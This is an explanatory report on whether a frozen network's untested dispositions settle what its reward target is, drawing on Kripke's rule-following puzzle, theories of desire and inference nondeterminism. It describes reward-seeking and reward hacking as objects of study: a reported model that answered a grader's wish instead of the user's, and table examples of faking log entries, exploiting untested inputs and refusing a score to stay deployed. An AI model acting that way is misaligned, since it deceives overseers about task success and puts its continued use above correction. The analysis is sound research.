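# Whether a frozen network's untested behavior already fixes its reward target

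## What is a reward target, and when do the candidates come apart?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by scoring its behavior and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. Some researchers expect networks trained this way to end up pursuing reward for its own sake, but "reward" could mean a number in a computer's memory, the approval of whatever process gave the score, or the result that process was meant to check for. All of these can occur together in training. A network's reward target is what it is actually pursuing, stated precisely enough to determine which outcomes would satisfy it.

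According to dispositionalism, a trained network can have a definite reward target even if no test has revealed it. The argument is that once the network is frozen, what it would do in every situation is fixed, and its responses to untested situations already make one target the right description and the others wrong.

### Training, policies and frozen weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard picture of how such a system learns from reward. An agent acts on an environment, receives an observation, and chooses its next action using a rule called the policy. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. *Understanding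 Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that the policy is then the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the training step to one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, Δθ for the change in them, and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and Ψ is a score for how well the action turned out. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The rule takes in a situation, an action and a score, but has no term for why the network produced the action.

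Freezing a network means switching this rule off so the weights keep their last values. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language-model agents stay frozen after release because continual retraining is costly and complex.

A frozen network's behavior can still change. According to *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), experience can affect behavior through the weights or through the context, which is the text the model has in front of it. Freezing prevents only changes to the weights. In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), models receive a growing record of their own earlier attempts and rewards, and their behavior shifts from one episode to the next with no change to the weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent with an external memory solved 22 of 84 tasks that it previously could not solve. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a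 single try 2.6 times as often as an agent that could only look things up in a fixed store.

The frozen network is still the same function, which maps its whole input, including memory and context, to output probabilities. Two copies with different memories may act differently on the same task because they receive different inputs. From here on, "policy" means that whole mapping.

### What "reward" could mean

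*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the behavior, such as a second model that marks the answers. Alongside a study that trained copies of a model on opposite beliefs about the grader, the paper describes a case involving an OpenAI model late in training. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

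Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a "reward optimizer" by its choices alone. Such a system reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, whether or not anything inside it represents reward. Neither definition specifies which thing called reward the system is after. A network that wanted the grader's good opinion would have reason to answer 4, and so would one that wanted a high number in a file. Researchers dispute whether networks come to seek reward at all. Turner argues that they generally will not, while *Physics of RL* offers a toy model in which sufficiently varied training selects for reward-seeking. The question here assumes a network that does seek reward.

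Suppose a model is being trained to write software. It submits code, and a grader runs tests and gives a verdict. The training program turns the verdict into a number, copies that number to a log, and uses it to update the weights. The developers want software that works. At least six candidate targets fit this arrangement. The table's examples about the weight update, the episode and deployment draw on *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

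| Candidate target | What would satisfy it | Example of pursuing it |
|---|---|---|
| The stored number | A high value where the computer records the reward | Changing the log entry from 0 to 1, although the update never reads the log |
| The grader's approval | A favorable verdict | Submitting code that breaks on rare inputs which the tests do not cover |
| The weight update | A high value in the calculation that changes the weights | Exploiting a bug to overwrite that value while the tests fail and the logged reward stays low |
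| Reward on the episode | A high score for the current stretch of work, whatever follows | Taking a guaranteed top score for bad conduct, knowing that developers will then retrain the model |
| Influence in deployment | Being the system that does the work after release | Refusing that same top score in order to stay in use |
| The intended outcome | Software that works | Repairing a fault that the tests would have let through |

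The six candidates differ in more than one way. The stored number, the grader's approval, the weight update and the intended outcome are different events in and around the scoring process. "Reward on the episode" and "influence in deployment" differ partly in how far into the future the target extends. A network's target could be the grader's approval for this episode only, or for as long as the network runs, so a full description of the target has to include both the outcome and the time period.

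Redwood Research defines an "episode" as the set of actions that share a reward, which may not match one conversation. If developers score a model separately for confessing that it cheated, the confession is a separate episode, and a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason, when confessing, to protect the score it got by cheating. In the same essay, Redwood Research treats all its categories as idealized and expects real systems not to fit neatly into them.

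### Why training can score them all alike

Usually, when the coding model writes a program that works, the tests pass, the grader approves, the score rises in both the log and the update, and the model moves a little closer to release. A network pursuing any of the six targets could have written the same program and would have received the same score and adjustment.

In one case the tie is exact. Redwood Research distinguishes a network that wants reward on the whole episode from one that cares only about the return on its current action. The return at time t is the sum of the rewards from then on,

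Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Training from human feedback usually sets γ to 1, as Lambert reports. If the grader also gives just one reward, at the end, then every term but the last is zero and every action has the same return, namely the reward on the episode. More training of this kind will never pull the two targets apart.

The other ties arise because two features happen to occur together. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes an agent that earns reward only by reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. Selecting agents for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the effect in a very small policy. Reward depended only on the quality of an action, but another trait rose during training when it correlated positively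 with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not rise or fall.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove a result about ties. They treat a network as a blend of several fixed policies, where policy i has share wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. Training changes only the shares. As it goes on, the share of every policy that earns less than the best average, r*, shrinks toward zero. Policies that tie for the best all escape this pressure, however differently they would act on inputs outside training. Between two of them, i and j, the one with the larger share at the start pulls further ahead. The reason is visible in the rate at which the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ changes, which works out as

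(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄)

with r̄ the blend's current average reward. The reward term is common to both policies, so it affects only the speed. Which of them gains depends entirely on the head start.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, applies the same mathematics to motives. In its model, one motive usually fails the task, while two others earn equal reward in training but lead to different behavior elsewhere. Runs that began with different proportions of the two successful motives looked identical throughout training, then diverged on new inputs. Geodesic cautions that this doesn't prove large language models behave the same way. Real training also changes the policies themselves, whereas the toy model only reweights them. Still, if two targets call for the same actions throughout training, the scores contain no information about which one the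 network has.

Training can reward one candidate target more than another. If a grader sometimes passes broken code, then over many episodes a network that aims for approval will earn more reward than one that aims for working software. Episodes where broken code would pass are divergent, meaning that the two targets lead to different actions. Training may include many divergent episodes by accident, but the hard case is when it includes none.

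### Unknown targets and missing ones

In this report, a network's target is underdetermined when the evidence does not reveal it, and indeterminate when there is no fact about it to reveal. Julius Caesar's blood group is underdetermined because he had one, but no record of it survives. Hamlet's is indeterminate because Shakespeare never gave him one. More testing can resolve an underdetermined target, but it can't help with an indeterminate one.

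People who study real models face both possibilities at once. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports tests on training versions of OpenAI's o3 model. A commenter there rejects the reading that the late version simply seeks reward on the episode, writing that "we can't tell what it is". The commenter allows that the techniques for telling such models apart may be too weak, and also that a model may not fit cleanly into any existing category. Weak techniques would leave the target underdetermined. A model that fits no category might have no definite target, or it might have a definite one that nobody has listed.

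Everything in training is compatible with either condition, so a case for a definite target has to draw on the network's dispositions as well as what it has done. In philosophy, a disposition is a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus and shattering is the manifestation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) matches these to the "if" and "then" parts of a conditional sentence.

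A disposition can exist even if it never manifests. A glass that is never struck can still be fragile. If a network's reward target is a disposition like fragility, a divergent episode is the stimulus and the choice the network would make is the manifestation. The network could then already have a target even if no such episode has ever occurred.

### The three-feature example

We can work through the question by hand in a toy world where every outcome has three yes-or-no features: the task is done (T), the grader approves (G), and the reward number is high (R). Three digits in that order describe an outcome completely, so 100 means that the task is done, the grader disapproves, and the reward number is low. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. The network always chooses between two of them, so there are 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs.

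Training contains only one pair, 111 against 000. Networks pursuing T, G or R all choose 111, so their records will be identical however many times the grader repeats the pair.

In the coding case, 100 is a working program that a faulty grader rejects, and 011 is a broken program that the grader accepts and the computer scores highly. Given a choice between them, a network whose target is T takes 100, and one whose target is G or R takes 011. Separating G from R requires a different pair, such as 010 and 101. Nine of the 28 pairs set at least two of the features against each other in this way. In the other 19, the features that differ all favor the same outcome.

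Suppose training ends before the network has encountered any of the nine divergent pairs, and its weights never change again. Nobody could tell from its behavior so far which feature is its reward target. Is there already a fact about which one it is, even without evidence to identify it?

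## Why think fixed weights already settle the target?

According to dispositionalism, the answer is yes. The argument has three premises:

1. Fixed weights determine the network's output on every possible input.
2. The candidate targets call for different outputs on some of those inputs.
3. Having a target consists in how the network would act across inputs.

The conclusion is that the network already has its target before any divergent episode takes place. In the three-feature example, the frozen weights determine whether the network would choose 100, where only the task is done, or 011, where the task is not done but approval and the reward number are both present. If it would choose 100, then by premise 3 its target was already neither approval nor the reward number when training ended.

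Premise 1 assumes that the frozen network is a single function of its whole input. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines a counterfactual output as one that the model might have given to a different prompt. In the paper's simplest account, this doesn't depend on what the model actually produced, so one can find out how the model would have responded to another prompt just by entering that prompt.

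It is much easier to learn what an AI system would do under various conditions than what a person would do. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this gives interpreters of AI systems an advantage. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and Chalmers calls such a belief dispositional. He expects a neural network's dispositional beliefs and goals to be in its weights, and the ones active at a given moment to be in its passing internal activity.

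Premise 2 is easy to grant in the three-feature example, where nine of the 28 pairs set features against each other. Premise 3 is the contentious one, and its appeal comes from cases like the fragile glass. Suppose a glass tumbler and a plastic one look the same, and nobody has ever dropped either. Their histories are alike, but only the glass one is fragile. Two networks with identical training records could differ in the same way, as the runs in Geodesic's toy model did, and a dispositionalist would say that their targets were different all along. On this view, each network has a determinate target even though the training record underdetermines it.

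### The plus and quus puzzle

The argument applies to networks an answer that some philosophers have given to a puzzle about arithmetic. Saul Kripke set out the puzzle in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains it in detail. Imagine a woman who has done many sums, all of them with numbers below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have said 5, because she has never used "+" to mean addition. She has used it to mean another function, "quus":

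x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The skeptic accepts that her memory is sound and that 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks what fact of any kind, whether about her behavior or her mind, made it true that she meant plus and not quus. If there isn't one, what she meant is indeterminate, and a better memory would not help.

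Her past sums correspond to the network's training record, and plus and quus correspond to two candidate targets. The question about 68 + 57 corresponds to the divergent episode.

The dispositional answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. If she had meant quus, she would have been disposed to say 5. She had this disposition before anyone asked, just as the tumbler was fragile before anyone dropped it.

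The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes how a child might acquire such a disposition, and the process is a lot like reinforcement learning. Her parents reward her for saying "table" when she sees a table and correct her when she uses the word for a chair. Eventually she uses it for tables she has never seen before. A dispositionalist can also say that someone disposed to call green things "green" until the year 2100, and blue things "green" from then on, doesn't mean green by the word even now. By the same reasoning, a network disposed to choose finished tasks until a certain date and high reward numbers afterward would never have had finished tasks as its target.

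Kripke's skeptic considers ten kinds of fact, including dispositions and the workings of machines such as calculators, and rejects them all. He objects that a person's dispositions are finite, that people are disposed to make mistakes, and that how someone would answer doesn't settle how they should answer.

### Desires as dispositions

Premise 3 resembles the action-based theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. In its simple version, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Janet can want a mango without trying to get one, because she would get one if it were more convenient.

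The simple version counts too many things as desires. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. By the same reasoning, a model that puts a needless apology in every reply would have apologizing as a target. Many philosophers therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This version also has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. That belief makes him nervous, and his nerves cause him to serve that way, although he has no wish to double-fault.

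A network's target is harder to infer from its outputs when those outputs also depend on its beliefs. A network that submits a broken program may be aiming for the grader's approval, or it may be aiming for working software and wrongly believe that its program works. The three-feature example avoids this complication by assuming that the network knows all three digits of each outcome.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note in *AI Wellbeing* that many dispositionalists define belief and desire in terms of each other. For Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this view, dispositions determine beliefs and desires only together. Some dispositionalists also count dispositions to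 form other mental states or to have conscious experiences, which need not show up in a network's outputs.

Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behavior makes sense as the rational result of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate this with an AI agent in a simulated town. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, and asked what activities they would like. The goal of planning the party explains these conversations, which would otherwise have little to connect them.

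Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires only if describing it in those terms explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. This view is too weak to support the argument that fixed weights settle the target, because a network could have a definite response to every input and still fail Dennett's test if its responses form no pattern that a desire would explain.

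A definition from AI safety research comes closer to premise 3. It makes a system's degree of goal-directedness depend only on its complete behavior across all environments, so a system that reasons and an enormous lookup table are equally goal-directed if they always act alike. Researchers can still inspect a system's internals to work out how it would behave. However, the definition leaves open which goal the system pursues, and two goals might fit the same complete behavior equally well.

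Other philosophers reject premise 3 outright. Representationalists, for example, explain beliefs and desires by structures inside the mind that stand for things in the world. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of this view about belief. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act in language models, and find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. If representation matters, the weights could settle a target through the network's internal structure even if its outputs did not.

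The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further theories of desire that have awkward implications for a frozen network. According to one, a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it disposes anyone to perform them. If functions come from history, as they do in evolution, two networks with the same weights could have different targets because they were made differently. According to the other, Timothy Schroeder's, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Taken literally, this implies that freezing a network's weights ends its desires, unless learning from context is enough to sustain them.

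### Does the target belong to the network?

Premise 3 assumes that the frozen network is what has the target, but Chalmers has a different view of what we are dealing with when we use a language model. He sets aside whether these systems really have desires and defines "quasi-desires" instead. A system has a quasi-desire for something if its behavior can be interpreted as desiring it, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists define desire itself this way, but Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-desire" means. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as calling quasi-desires "cheap". For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-desire to cover the apartment.

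The definition is easy to meet, but that isn't a problem here, because a network could pursue reward without having a mind. The problem is that the argument needs a single target, and the definition doesn't guarantee that an appropriate scheme will pick out only one.

Chalmers also asks what has the quasi-desires. He rejects the model itself, because weights are only numbers until hardware runs them. He also rejects the hardware, because one machine handles many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. He then considers a virtual copy of the model that persists across machines, but a service can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to replace whatever the user is talking to. He settles on a thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before. His abstract for the Simons Foundation talk *What We Talk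 to When We Talk to Language Models* also ties these "quasi-agents" to threads of conversational memory.

If Chalmers is right, one frozen network could give rise to many targets. Suppose that after one opening prompt it always chooses finished tasks, and after another it always chooses high reward numbers. The same weights determine both patterns, but each pattern belongs to a different thread.

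Congdon doubts that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are much use if a prompt can reverse them. For example, telling a model to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once. A dispositionalist can reply that the villainous behavior was already part of the policy, because the policy covers every possible context. This reply defends premise 1 but gives up the idea that the network has one target. The weights would instead settle which target each context produces.

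There are other candidates, both smaller and larger. Congdon points out that a developer could alternate between two models from one token to the next, and suggests that any thread exists only at the level of single tokens. Producing one token seems too brief to pursue anything over an episode. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, consider the characters that a language model simulates. Jonathan Birch thinks such characters exist only in the user's imagination, partly because several models may take part in simulating one of them. Keeling and Street argue against this view.

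Dispositionalists can avoid choosing among these candidates by considering one context at a time. In the three-feature example, this means changing the pair of outcomes on offer while keeping the rest of the input the same.

### From a table of choices to a target

Even with a single context and a fully informed network, fixed choices do not guarantee a fixed target. We can measure the gap by counting policies. Suppose the network always makes the same choice for the same pair. Its policy is then a table of 28 choices, one for each pair. Training determines the choice between 111 and 000 and leaves the other 27 open, so 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 policies fit the training record perfectly.

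Very few of the policies that fit training have a single feature as their target. Four of the eight outcomes have T, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 pairs in which only one outcome has it. A network whose target is T must choose that outcome in all 16. In the other 12 pairs the outcomes are tied on T, so it can choose either one, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 policies. The same is true of G and R. No policy is counted twice, because any two features conflict on some pair. The total is 3 × 4,096 = 12,288, or about one in 10,900 of the policies that fit training.

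A single feature may be too narrow an idea of a target. A network might prefer whichever outcome has more of the three features and break ties in a fixed order, which would be a definite target even though it isn't T, G or R. To include every such target, we can count all the policies that match a ranking of the eight outcomes from best to worst. There are 8! = 40,320 rankings, and half of them put 111 above 000.

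| Policies that fit training | Number |
|---|---|
| All of them | 134,217,728 |
| Always favor one single feature, with ties broken in any way | 12,288 |
| Match a consistent ranking of the outcomes | 20,160 |
| Do at least one of these two things | 30,720 |

The last figure is smaller than the sum of the two above it because 1,728 policies do both. That leaves more than 134 million policies that fit training but neither favor one feature throughout nor match any ranking. One of them might choose a finished task (100) over approval (010), approval over a high number (001), and a high number over a finished task. Its weights determine each of these choices, but no ranking can produce all three.

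Many of the policies in this count are absurd. Some choose 000 over 110, for example, which means they prefer nothing to a finished task that the grader approves. We can exclude these by assuming that when one outcome has every feature of the other and at least one more, the network always chooses it. This determines 19 of the 28 choices and leaves only the nine divergent pairs open, so 2⁹ = 512 policies remain. Of these, 48 match a consistent ranking, and 12 of the 48 always favor one feature. The other 464 contain cycles of preference.

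These numbers are not probabilities, because training doesn't pick a policy at random. It may be much more likely to produce an orderly policy than the count suggests. The count shows only that a network can have a fixed table of choices without having a fixed target. By premise 3, there is a definite answer to whether the network has a target, but that answer could be no.

To reach the conclusion that the network has one particular target, the argument needs a further premise:

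4. The network's choices fit exactly one target.

The four premises could fail for different reasons:

| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fixed weights determine every output | Does a frozen network always respond to the same input in the same way, and does it have a response to every input? |
| 2. The candidates call for different outputs on some inputs | Do those inputs count if the network will almost never receive them? |
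| 3. Having a target consists in how the network would act | Could a network have a target that its behavior would never show? If a mechanism in the weights blocks the behavior, is the target still there? What distinguishes failing at one target from succeeding at another? |
| 4. The choices fit exactly one target | Would several targets still fit if we knew everything the network would do? Do real trained networks behave consistently enough for any target to fit? |

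## Does a frozen network have one fixed output for every input?

Premise 1, that fixed weights determine the network's output on every possible input, is not quite right for a language model, because the weights alone give only probabilities for the next token. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. That system needs a decoding rule to turn the probabilities into an actual token.

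### From probabilities to a choice

The network first gives each token i a raw score zᵢ, known as a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The operator sets the temperature, τ. Lowering it shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest scores without changing how the tokens rank. Two common decoding rules are sampling, which draws a token at random according to these probabilities, and greedy decoding, which engineers call "temperature zero" and which always takes the most probable token.

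Suppose a network in the three-feature example assigns probability 0.7 to 100 (only the task is done) and 0.3 to 011 (approval and a high number without the task). With greedy decoding, it chooses 100 every time, as would a network whose target is the finished task. With sampling, it chooses 011 in about three runs out of ten.

Greedy decoding can give a different answer from the one sampling gives most often. If an answer has a 40% chance of opening with words that lead to 100, and a 30% chance of each of two other openings that both lead to 011, greedy decoding picks 100, although 60% of sampled answers would end in 011.

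### Why temperature zero still leaves some variation

Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same input, though in theory it shouldn't. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

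The order changes because servers process many users' prompts together in batches, and the hardware adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

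The variation is therefore not random in the way that sampling is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 steps when each text was run alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 steps (0.19%), and at each of these the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Rerunning the texts alone gave the same top tokens as the first run. In a separate test with more precise 32-bit arithmetic, batching did not change any top tokens.

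A near-tie between two words can still have a large effect on the rest of the output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. In one pair of runs, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75% and 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on the other, which reversed their order. For a model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with zero when the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

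Rounding affects the probabilities too, so the weights alone do not fix even those exactly. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times, varying the other prompts in the batch. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. This is because, under softmax, a small change in a token's score noticeably changes its probability only when another token's score is close.

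Rounding can change a model's choice as well as its wording, though it rarely does, and the choice is what matters for a reward target. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size affects a model's decision to refuse or comply with a request. Automatic scoring flagged many changes, but a manual review of 63 candidates found only 17 real ones, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a further test of 55 prompts that had looked unstable, 22 changed label on the standard system and none did with batch-invariant routines.

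If the grader is a language model, its verdicts can also vary between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that at temperature zero, the verdicts of two OpenAI models still flipped 2.8% and 7.9% of the time, and the rate reached 50% on one question. The three-feature example treats the grader's approval as a yes or no, but a real grader may approve some outcomes only some of the time.

### Is a probabilistic disposition enough?

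A dispositionalist can accept all this and say that the weights fix a set of probabilities. Dispositions can be probabilistic. An atom of radium-226, for example, has an even chance of decaying within about 1,600 years.

The weights also fix more than the odds of a single choice. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is a product, in which each token depends on the ones before it:

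P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Dispositionalism can handle a network that chooses between 100 and 011 with even odds, though the case looks hopeless at first. The network might be indifferent between them, or it might pick one target at random at the start of each episode and keep it. If we offer the same pair twice in one episode, an indifferent network repeats its first choice half the time, while one that has picked a target repeats it every time. The frozen weights already determine which pattern the network would show.

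In the second case, though, the argument leads to a different conclusion. Before the episode starts, the network has an even chance of pursuing each target. Its dispositions are definite, and they establish that it has no single target yet. Probabilities are enough for premise 1, but they can support the conclusion that the network has one target only if they consistently favor the same target.

### What exactly is frozen

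Shanahan describes how a chatbot is built from the bare model. One loop repeatedly samples tokens to make a reply, and a second loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Developers can then add images, web search, or the ability to run code. Most of this can change even when the weights are frozen.

| Part of the system | Do frozen weights fix it? | Its effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
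| Next-token probabilities for a given input | Yes, apart from rounding | They say how likely each continuation is |
| Number format, hardware and batch size | No | They can decide near-ties |
| Decoding rule and temperature | No | They turn probabilities into tokens |
| Context, stored memory and results from tools | No | They make up the input |
| Any search over several attempts | No | It selects which attempt to use |

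Memory and tool results are compatible with premise 1 because they reach the network as part of its input. The decoding rule and the search procedure are different because they act on the network's output. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) compares ways for an agent to carry lessons from one attempt to the next. On the same examples, written reflections on earlier attempts significantly improved results when the system searched through a branching tree of actions, but not when it picked the best of several complete attempts.

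A search procedure could give a system a target that the network inside it lacks. Suppose the network that chooses 011 with probability 0.3 answers ten times, and a second program submits whichever answer the grader would rate highest. The chance that at least one of the ten answers is 011 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so the whole system pursues approval almost every time, although the network alone usually chooses the finished task. A claim about a frozen network's target must therefore either concern the network's own probabilities or specify the decoding rule and search procedure used with it.

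### The finitude objection

Premise 1 also requires a response to every input, and there are a great many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Nearly all possible prompts up to a fixed length are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests estimating the number of meaningful ones by counting only the tokens that could sensibly come next. If there were ten of those at each step after the first, about 10¹⁰⁰⁴ prompts would remain, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe. Both this number and the total number of prompts are far too large to test, but they are finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses this finiteness to describe text generation as movement among a finite set of states.

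Finiteness matters because Kripke objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The skeptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for such numbers. Everything the person is disposed to say then fits both functions, so her dispositions don't determine which one she means.

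Simon Blackburn replies that ordinary dispositions are also unlimited in a sense. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before anyone could get it there. He argues that a person likewise has an extended disposition to give the sum of enormous numbers, because she would give it if her ordinary dispositions could operate on them.

Paul Boghossian argues that the two cases differ. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri without becoming a different kind of object, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the enormous numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion now.

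Boghossian's rejoinder succeeds against Blackburn's adder, but a frozen network is more like the glass, because any one of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts could be run through the same network on the same hardware. Nobody could run them all, but premise 1 requires only that each prompt has a response.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, press the skeptic's case against language models. They ask how someone who appeals to dispositions can know that theirs is for plus and not quus. They also show that models trained on addition are almost perfect at the lengths they trained on, but that their accuracy collapses on longer sums. Both points are good reasons not to trust a training record. However, a model that fails on long sums still has a definite disposition on those sums, though not a disposition to add. The question of how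 anyone could know shows that the evidence underdetermines the disposition, but leaves open whether the disposition itself is indeterminate.

The candidate targets differ in situations that take only a sentence to describe, such as a faulty grader rejecting a working program, so a reward target does not need an infinite domain as addition does. The finitude problem does return for very large rewards. Finitely many prompts can describe only finitely many amounts of reward, so some amount is larger than any of them. A network that always wants more reward and one that wants more only up to that amount could act identically on every input they can receive. A dispositionalist has to accept that nothing in their behavior makes one description right. This leaves the target indeterminate beyond that amount, but has no bearing on whether the network is after reward numbers or finished tasks.

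### What counts as a breakdown?

Kripke also made an argument about machines, which Burgess (2016) reconstructs from a 1984 lecture in *Kripke on Functionalism*. The argument is against functionalism, which in one version compares mental states to the states of a program that could run on different hardware. If a brain or a machine multiplies, something must make it true that it is running a multiplication program.

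A machine's outputs alone can't determine which function it computes, because every physical machine has limited storage, makes occasional errors and eventually stops working. No real calculator gives the right product for every pair of numbers. Burgess invents a rival function, "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. He then asks what makes a machine a multiplier rather than a nultiplier.

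A machine breaks down when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, which depends on the program we take it to be running. If it gave zero for a number above N, it could be a faulty multiplier or a working "nultiplier", a machine that is supposed to give zero for such numbers. Saying that it would give the product if it never broke down therefore assumes that it is a multiplier. In Burgess's account, "malfunctioning" describes a relation between a device and a program, so the physics of the device does not determine which program is the right one.

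Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) presents the problem as circular. We have to set aside a machine's breakdowns to work out which function it computes, but we can't recognize a breakdown without already knowing that function.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that the standard account of physical computation can escape the circle with a "very minor and natural elaboration". Chalmers supports part of this defense in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, which answers Hilary Putnam's claim that any ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine with a finite number of states. Chalmers argues that, on a proper definition, a system must meet very demanding conditions to implement a particular automaton. This would prevent a rock from counting as a calculator, but it would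 not by itself determine which of two programs a machine implements if they differ only on inputs too large for the machine to handle.

Premise 1 can avoid most of this dispute because it requires a fact about the network's outputs on a finite set of inputs, not an infinite function. It also requires a way to exclude accidents, such as a stray particle that flips a bit in memory and changes the answer. The makers of the hardware and software provide a standard for this by specifying what each operation should return, including how to round. Burgess notes that people overlook Kripke's problem in ordinary computers because of human designs of this kind. A dispositionalist who relies on this standard is using an extrinsic fact, one about the machine's surroundings, to say which outputs count as the network's own.

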